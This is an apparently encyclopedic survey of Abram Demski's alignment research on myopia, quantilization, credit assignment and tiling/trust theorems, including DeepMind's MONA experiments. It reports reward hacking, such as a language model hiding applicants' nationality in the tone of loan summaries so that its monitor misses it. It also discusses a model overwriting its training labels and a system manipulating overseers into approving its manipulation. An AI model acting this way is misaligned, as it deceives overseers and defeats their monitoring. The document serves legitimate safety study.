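A system that optimizes a mixture of possible goals can also sacrifice the goal people really have. Suppose it gives 40% probability to that goal and 60% to a set of rival goals, and measures success at each from 0 to 1. A plan that achieves 0.5 on every goal has an expected score of 0.5. A plan that achieves 0 on the real goal and 1 on all the rivals scores 0.6, so the system chooses it. Demski first estimated that the real goal is guaranteed some consideration only if its probability is above 1/2. He expected actual cases to be less bad, since goals that fit the same evidence about people should overlap, but he had no proof that the overlap would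 survive heavy optimization.

Armstrong replied that the one-half figure assumes that losses on the real goal grow roughly in proportion to the resources taken from it. If human values collapse whenever one important thing is missing, a system that knows this will avoid plans that remove any such thing. Demski agreed that some assumption of this kind was necessary but preferred one about how the system learns its candidate goals.

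Another reader argued that a system in doubt would ask people before doing anything that scored badly under one of its candidate goals. Demski answered that asking has drawbacks, and that at some point the system will have learned all it can. A plan may still score very low under one of the remaining candidates, but high scores under the others can outweigh that. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them would prevent this, since a zero under any candidate makes the whole product zero. Demski mentioned that rule only to show that alternatives exist, and expected it to have problems too.

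For adversarial Goodhart, Demski looked to randomization, particularly quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by the imperfect measure, and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, the quantilizer chooses a disastrous one at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer might choose one every time. The reader objected that the best 1% of all arrangements of the Earth's atoms would still be mostly worthless. Demski replied that the distribution is over actions, such as commands to a robot's motors, not arrangements of atoms. The protection therefore depends on how good the ordinary actions are.

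Demski left causal Goodhart out of the post because it raises the whole question of how an agent should reason about its actions. A reader suggested that mixing several measures helps with causal Goodhart, because the true cause of what people want should raise most of them at once. Demski gave the counterexample of a system that is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. If an object that serves as both is less efficient than either, the system will gamble on one and ignore the other.

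The *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, reached a similar conclusion. It added that the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data, so the agent must rely on its prior where the prior is hardest to specify. Demski argued only that nobody had made a clear case that maximizing expected value under uncertainty is safe, not that it is wrong. His critics introduced further assumptions but did not refute this claim.

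### Predictors that should not steer

Quantilization limits how hard an agent optimizes, but one can also limit the ways in which it optimizes. A predictor can reduce its errors by changing its forecasts to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its forecasts, and its users want it to change only the forecasts. Demski uses the term partial agency for optimizing some of one's effects while ignoring others. He had long assumed that such limits were artificial and that capable agents would tend to outgrow them. In *Partial Agency* (2019), he observed that they seem to be common in nature and are exactly what one wants for prediction. The post is the first in a sequence of six that includes *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine whose forecasts can help bring about what they predict.

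As an illustration, suppose a trusted forecaster announces the probability *q* that a bank will fail, and depositors react. If the forecaster announces 50%, enough of them withdraw their money to make the true probability *p* equal to 50%. If it announces 99%, nearly all of them withdraw, and *p* becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once announced. The forecaster's expected log loss, a standard penalty for forecasting errors, is

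−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

This comes to about 0.69 for the 50% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast. A forecaster that treats *p* as a fixed fact about the world has no reason to move away from either forecast once it is there, or to prefer one to the other. A forecaster that optimizes through its own influence on *p* prefers 99%, and the bank fails. The 99% forecast also has the lower expected penalty under squared error, at 0.01 compared with 0.25. The winning forecast need not be accurate. If announcing 90% produced a 95% chance of failure, the expected log loss would be about 0.22, far better than for an accurate 50% forecast.

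Machine learning engineers can sometimes impose the restriction with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to ignore one path of influence when calculating how to adjust a model. Demski compares this to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which each player chooses the best reply to the others' strategies. Each player treats those strategies as fixed, even if the others can predict that player's choice and respond to it.

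### How training affects the restriction

Myopia is the form of partial agency in which a system ignores effects beyond the current step, episode or prediction. Demski argued that ordinary training for prediction tends to produce it.

A predictor might answer questions in pairs, where a slightly dishonest answer to question 1 would make question 2 easy. One hypothesis inside the predictor, the manipulator, gives the dishonest answer. A rival hypothesis answers question 1 honestly and gives the same easy answer to question 2. Both do equally well on question 2, but the manipulator does worse on question 1. If the manipulator gives the true answer to question 1 half the probability that its rival does, Bayesian updating halves its weight relative to the rival with each pair, and after ten pairs the rival leads by 1,024 to 1. Demski calls such rivals parasites because they benefit from the manipulation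 without doing worse on question 1. Eventually the manipulator has too little weight to affect the answers, and the manipulation stops.

He expected a neural network trained on one question at a time to behave similarly. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its behaviour, differs because it can credit early actions with later rewards, and so can strengthen strategies that accept less reward now for more later. Demski also noted that the parasite argument no longer applies if training produces a single coherent planner inside the network, because few competing parts will be able to exploit the planner's work.

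Wei Dai pointed out another gap. A capable enough model might seize the computer and overwrite the stored label that the training program compares with its current answer. Such a model could change the world to fit its forecast even while ignoring every future question. Demski agreed and concluded that myopia was probably a weaker condition than the one he wanted.

He made the difference more precise in *Defining Myopia* (2019), where the weight *f*_n(*i*) is how much the reward at step *i* counts in decision *n*. Absolute myopia sets the weight to 1 when *i* = *n* and to 0 otherwise. This removes the forecaster's motive to answer question 1 dishonestly for the sake of question 2, but not its motive to announce that the bank has a 99% chance of failing, because it gets the benefit on that same forecast. Under a broader definition, an agent is myopic if it passes up certain gains that it could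 take without any overall loss. This definition covers the bank example, but Demski found it unsatisfying because it describes only what the agent fails to do.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher whose notion of myopia had prompted the posts, wanted an objective that depends only on an agent's output, not on the output's consequences. Demski worried that one can rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected results. Hubinger answered that he meant to exclude functions that depend on the output through its consequences, which restates the requirement but doesn't show how to train for it. Another reader said the post left them more confused about what myopia meant. Demski replied that he was using the word to point to a group of related examples, and that any definition, including his own, was probably premature.

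In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell questioned whether a predictor would steer at all, suggesting that its model of the world might include the predictor as just one more object. That would make deliberate steering less likely, but a self-fulfilling pattern can develop without it. If people follow a forecast, their behaviour becomes more regular, the next forecast reflects the regularity, and they follow that one too.

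Rohin Shah offered a simpler explanation of partial agency. Training algorithms usually assume that each example is an independent sample, so they can't represent the influence of one example on the next. Demski at first accepted this, then changed his mind because the parasite argument also works for Bayesian predictors that don't assume independence. Shah also thought the real distinction was between accuracy as a means and as an end. Demski didn't dispute that accuracy is usually a means, but said this doesn't explain how a system can pursue it by changing only its beliefs.

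### Assigning credit for outcomes

If prediction tends towards myopia, learning to act may too. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski considers an agent that takes a crucial action at step 12 and receives the payoff at step 32. To learn from the payoff, the agent must work out which of its actions deserves the credit. A predictor has an easier task, because once the answer arrives, it knows which forecast was wrong and in which direction to correct it. An agent that acts sees the result of what it did, but not what the alternatives would have brought.

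It therefore needs some assumption about what affects what. A company that loses money uses its knowledge of production and sales to decide which department is at fault. A chess program can assume that the result of one game depends only on the moves in that game. Actor-critic methods learn to estimate total future reward, and credit an action when the estimate rises afterward. A reader proposed the Shapley value, a formula that divides a joint payoff according to how much worse the group would have done without each member. Demski answered that computing it requires a model of what would have happened without each member.

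A learning system that assigns credit using poor assumptions can reward parasites, which are parts that contribute nothing. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began to develop learning systems made of many small rules that rewarded one another for useful work. Each rule passed some of its reward back to the rules that had activated it, so a rule that contributed nothing could accumulate reward by activating useful ones.

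Demski drew a much bolder conjecture from this. If learning to act always requires a model, and models always bring some form of myopia, then no learning procedure reliably produces full agency. He called parts of the argument "potentially crazy" and said he did not give it high probability.

A critic proposed REINFORCE as a counterexample to the conjecture. This algorithm strengthens all the actions that preceded a reward, without estimating which of them helped. Demski replied that the standard version treats each episode as self-contained, which is itself a simple model. The critic then suggested dropping the episodes and giving less credit to actions further in the past, arguing that actions should be wrongly blamed about as often as they are wrongly credited, so the errors should average out. Demski conceded that this was a plausible counterexample, since one can read the declining credit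 as how much the agent cares about distant rewards rather than as a belief about causes. He added that the method might still need a world that keeps returning to similar situations. The concession removes much of the support for the conjecture, though crediting actions without a good model is still slow and noisy in practice.

A commenter called Ofer argued that evolutionary algorithms would not be myopic, because candidates that made later tasks easier would outperform the rest. Demski answered that other members of the population would benefit from the easier tasks too, without having spent any effort on making them easier, and Ofer withdrew the argument.

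### Experiments on short-sighted training

Demski tested none of this on trained models. The closest experiments came later, in *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team studied multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to set up a way of earning high reward that its designers would reject. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of present and future rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only the current step's reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, provided each step looks sensible to the overseer.

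The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

| Task | Possible hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a coding problem, then code that passes them (10 runs per method) | Write correct but very easy tests | Higher training reward, worse code on hidden tests | Lower training reward, better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewrite (5 runs per method) | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on it |
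| Push one box into a hole on a small grid, watched by a camera | Block the camera and score with two boxes | Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera | The agent pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each had two steps. In the loan data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it every time. Models with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of it imposed penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one example, the model described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then based its decision on that tone.

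The team also tried judging each rewrite by its results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the score of that decision served as the approval for the rewrite. The hack returned, even though the model being trained was still optimizing only one step. It learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary.

This result is the most directly relevant to Demski's question. A short horizon prevented manipulation that was rewarded at a later step, but failed once the manipulation's effects changed the reward for the current step. *Defining Myopia* describes the same gap between a predictor that ignores future questions and one that doesn't steer. The experiments provide no evidence about his claim that training for prediction becomes myopic by default, because the researchers imposed the short horizon themselves. They also did not test self-fulfilling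 forecasts.

Shah had told Demski in 2019 that any trainable form of partial agency would probably handicap a powerful system too much. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method, MONA, may handicap a system. They doubt that it could easily have found "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to expert players, and they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between the two methods on the grid. It also introduced several ways of learning the approval signal from data, to study how protection weakens as approval depends more on outcomes.

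Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted system either. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which is how the trained system reasons. *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways a system could acquire longer-term aims anyway, for example by imitating people who have them.

Demski's distinction between looking ahead and steering predicts where a short horizon will fail, but not how often training would produce a system that exploits the gap. The MONA experiments do not provide that rate, because the researchers designed each task so that hacking would be rewarded. In the coding task, they even told the model that it was a "bad programmer", to leave room for training to improve it. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require systems trained on tasks that nobody had designed to reward hacking.

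## Theorems about when one agent can trust another

A safeguard on an AI system is worth little if the system would remove it given the chance. Since leaving MIRI, Demski has worked mainly on when an agent that could change itself would choose to keep its current properties, which he treats as a question of trust.

His call for research partners, *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), explains why. If an AI system would drop its safety constraints at the first opportunity, its makers are in effect fighting it, because they have to make sure the opportunity never comes. Demski called this line of research perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, since it directly addresses how people could have good grounds to trust an AI. He knew of nobody else still working on it.

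### What trust means here

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define a trustor as trusting a trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when it has the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, meaning that it does not prefer to modify those selves in ways that could remove the properties. The term comes from the way a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

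The definition depends on which modifications are available. A driver whose only way to modify an unreliable car is to cut its brakes would leave the car alone, and so counts as trusting it. A theorem about trust is therefore stronger when it covers more kinds of modification.

Demski and colleagues want theorems for four relations. One is between an AI system and its successors, where tiling would preserve safety properties as the system changes. Another is between agents in general, where tiling is a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes,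 since its choice can't change what is in them. Before the prediction, though, it would choose to turn itself into an agent that takes only the closed box.

Asking whether people can trust an AI system means asking whether those who built AI to a given design would have reason to wish they had built it differently. An AI system that trusts people does not want to prevent, encourage or manipulate their attempts to modify it or shut it down, a property safety researchers call corrigibility.

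Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began the study of tiling in 2013 with agents that act only on what they can prove. To trust a successor, such an agent would have to accept that any action the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that could prove this about its own proofs could also prove every action safe, so the agent can't fully trust a successor that reasons in the same system. Armstrong pointed out that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

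In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski said he had lost interest in the logical approach. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious. He also thought it was better to aim to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove each action safe. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

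The theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that already acts as it would have committed to act should not need to bind itself.

Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging" shows how far this goes. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid up on heads. The agent knows the rules and learns that the coin has landed heads. Paying now is a pure loss, so causal decision theory refuses. So does evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Before the flip, however, being an agent that pays is worth

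½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

and being one that refuses is worth nothing, so UDT pays. An agent following either of the other theories would want to bind itself to pay before the flip, which means its decision theory does not tile.

Wei Dai proposed two versions of UDT. On observing *o*, UDT 1.0 picks the action *a* that maximizes

E(utility | I do *a* on observing *o*)

where the expectation uses the agent's original beliefs, not updated ones. UDT 1.1 picks a whole policy π, which specifies an action for every possible observation, to maximize

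E(utility | my policy is π)

The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, after which someone erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, so it presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. Suppose it thinks its other choice is red with probability *q*, whatever it presses now. Pressing red is then worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red can therefore press red twice and win only $5.

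### Three theorems about self-modification

In *Understanding Trust*, a self-modifying action fixes in advance how the agent will respond to certain observations. Each such action has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits. A policy's "effective policy" replaces every self-modification with its imitation and includes the responses that the self-modifications would have forced, so it produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

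The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption about the world, which Demski and colleagues call policy fairness: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, but not for running on the wrong kind of chip. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification:

1. Take any policy π that involves self-modification, and let π′ be its effective policy.
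2. Since π′ contains no self-modification, it is its own effective policy. So π and π′ have the same effective policy.
3. By policy fairness, π and π′ have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification.

The agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is, so the theorem does not guarantee that it won't modify itself. Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise the world could punish agents for staying as they are.

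Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one enormous calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another. They want theorems that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires that a trustor be able to trust a trustee without predicting exactly what it will do.

UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it makes each choice while unsure of its other choices. Its first theorem adds an assumption called policy coordination, which says that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy, considered alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual choice. The button example violates this assumption when the agent expects to press red, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but switching just one press to green looks like a mistake.

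The proof is short when the assumption holds. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one, so each action in the effective policy looks at least as good as any self-modification the agent would have chosen. But the result depends almost entirely on this assumption. The agent trusts itself because it assumes its own decisions are good, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

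Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 by having the agent reason about its own decision rule. Imagine an agent that can use the morning to lock in its afternoon action. The theorem assumes:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification fixes exactly one other response and can't force a further modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Locking in an afternoon action is worth the same as pretending to lock it in and then taking it anyway.
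- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from letting a calculation pick the afternoon half of the best pair of actions as from the best pair it could name outright.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the afternoon action that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the afternoon, though it need not know what it will choose.

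Locking in an action can't be worth more than the best pair of actions. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if the afternoon action in that pair comes from a calculation instead. By the last two assumptions, it believes its later self will make an equivalent calculation without any lock, so it gains nothing by locking in an action.

This technically satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent need not know its later action. But faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know how good that action will be, or else to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Suppose an agent values one afternoon action at $8, which is the highest of its valuations. It has not compared them all, however, and expects its eventual choice to be worth only $6. It will lock in the $8 action, even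 though it would have chosen that action anyway. An agent with limited time to think could easily be in this position.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 follow-up, weakens the assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't enlarge the error. If the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error shrinks to zero. To guarantee this without further assumptions about how its choices interact, the agent has to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. It can try imitating a modification instead of actually making it. An agent facing a single irreversible decision can't learn this way, and the proof still covers only modifications that fix one response.

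### Commitments by an agent that is still thinking

The theorems also assume that the agent starts with sensible beliefs. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has done little computation, so commitments based on them would be arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want an agent that relies on its later, better beliefs unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this by changing the counterfactual mugging. Omega now uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice flips. After 20 heads in a row, the agent should give heads a probability of 21/22 on the next flip. If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, paying is worth

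(1/22) × $100 − (21/22) × $10 = −$5

and UDT 1.1 refuses. Suppose instead that Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across every run of practice flips it might have seen. Then a willingness to pay after 20 heads also brings in money in worlds where the flips went differently, and UDT 1.1 pays. It uses the evidence exactly when Omega does.

Nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking. One obstacle is that it is unclear what counts as an observation in that case. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation. UDT must then weigh every list the agent might come to hold, but a sentence that states a whole list is far longer than any sentence the inductor has yet assigned a probability to.

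Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction partly solves this. It keeps the inductor's probabilities for ordinary sentences and adds probabilities for these very long ones. The added probabilities must make today's probability for any claim equal the average of the probabilities that tomorrow's possible lists assign to it, weighted by how likely each list is. For example, an agent that gives a claim 60% might allow a 1/3 chance that tomorrow's list gives it 80% and a 2/3 chance that it gives 50%. If the 80% list arrives, the agent does a Bayesian update on that fact and moves to 80%. This restores the Bayesian update that logical induction had abandoned and gives UDT something to treat as an observation.

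The construction also allows a useless solution, in which the agent is certain every day that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's and so gives any change probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more consistency conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 work here, but they have no proof. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier combined UDT with logical induction, but the resulting version was, by their account, not very good, and it produced no tiling theorem.

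In "Communication & Trust", a paper dated September 2025, Demski made what he considered an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*. The earlier paper puts self-modifying actions in a separate class and assumes that they always work. The later one drops that division and lets the agent give any action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to the position of an embedded agent, for which even an ordinary action might damage the hardware it runs on.

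### Whether to keep UDT

*Coherent Care* (2026), which Demski wrote to prepare for his next tiling theorem, defends UDT to friends who are still unconvinced. Some think UDT just answers a different question, about which policy is best rather than which action is best. Demski replies that a decision problem has to include an account of how an agent could come to face it.

In the "smoking lesion" problem, a genetic condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking does no harm. Under causal decision theory, the agent should smoke. But if everyone follows the theory, smokers are no more likely than anyone else to have the condition, so an agent that knows it follows the theory can't believe that the statistics apply to itself. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put a causal agent into this problem, so he proposes judging decision theories on problems where the agent's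 beliefs after an observation match the true frequencies. By that standard, UDT does best on average in the counterfactual mugging.

The philosopher David Lewis argued that a decision theory should also advise agents who don't fully know themselves. Demski answers that someone designing an agent would not deliberately build in this flaw, but he admits that calibrated beliefs are often unrealistic. He also describes a stricter standard that favours ordinary updating and requires an agent to have accurate beliefs about whether its situation is real or only part of Omega's prediction. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent asked for $10 might then think the request is equally likely to be real or imagined by Omega, and could decide to pay without UDT.

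Another drawback of UDT is that someone has to supply its original beliefs. A decision problem doesn't specify them, and it is unclear which mathematical truths they should include. Demski thinks this is a serious problem for trust between people and AI systems, since the two may not even describe the world in the same terms.

### Modelling human trust in AI

By 2026 Demski had given these questions lower priority. In a description of his research for MATS, an AI safety training programme, he wrote that he wanted to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. His new model uses two logical inductors that update in the ordinary way, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress. He uses it to study when one inductor should trust the other.

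Demski's essay *Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025) shows why one agent can't always trust another. Alice "endorses" Bob's beliefs if she expects she would adopt them on learning what they were. The strong self-trust condition is the special case in which Bob is Alice's later self. An AI system that fully endorsed its own later beliefs would be corrigible in one respect. If it could tell on Tuesday that people would train it on Wednesday to believe it should already have shut down, it would shut down on Tuesday. But it could also manipulate those people into approving of the manipulation, and would then treat their approval as correct.

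As a remedy, Demski proposes that the system trust its future beliefs only if it expects to reach them legitimately. He lists dozens of signs of legitimate reasoning, from logical validity to whether people have had a chance to object, and assumes that no simple theory covers them all. AI systems would have to learn what legitimacy is by working with people. This would be safe only if a system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy tended to correct its mistakes instead of compounding them. Demski concedes that a system could easily be catastrophic if it recognized most kinds of manipulation but missed a few.

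One reader objected that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that applying different ones could lead to incompatible results. If so, there may be no single ideal for an approximately legitimate system to approach. The objection is serious because Demski has not yet said how to measure whether a system's idea of legitimacy is close enough.

Trust between two inductors also requires a way to match their concepts. Demski's main hope for this is *Condensation*, Eisenstat's theory of concepts. He hopes it will help define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still holds when an agent changes the basic terms it uses to describe the world. In *Research Reflections* (2025) he discussed possible links between this theory and other accounts of abstraction, but wrote that he had "only glimpsed murkily" the point where they might meet.

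### Distance from practice

Demski agrees that the work is far from practical use. *Seeking Collaborators* describes tiling results as "very theoretical" and says they have a long way to go before they yield advice that isn't already obvious. He can imagine fully solving the problem of computational uncertainty and still learning little about when people should trust AI, because the solution might cover only AI systems whose values are already fixed.

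Demski argues that the work should continue because a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. In another description of his research for MATS, he explains that experiments alone may not supply that argument, because intelligent agents can deliberately break patterns that had been reliable. He also tries "guessing ahead" to what a finished theory would recommend, to find ideas that researchers could test on current systems. In January 2026 he wrote up what he would study if he worked directly on language models, and soon found someone interested in trying experiments based on it.

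A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* questioned whether safety research needs a theory of self-modification. In present-day deep learning, a fixed algorithm trains the system. The commenter argued that such a system could become very powerful without rewriting that algorithm, and that its safety might then be easier to establish. Demski asked how anyone could be confident that the system would not improve itself. If nobody knows what algorithm the trained network has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also thought it was not enough to know what training would eventually converge to, because interesting systems would take too long to converge. The commenter replied that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would cover any agents inside it, but thought people were nowhere near able to provide one.

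Demski's reply shows that a fixed training algorithm is not enough for safety. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* don't establish safety either, because they apply to an agent that is known to follow UDT, and we don't know whether unknown agents inside a network follow it.
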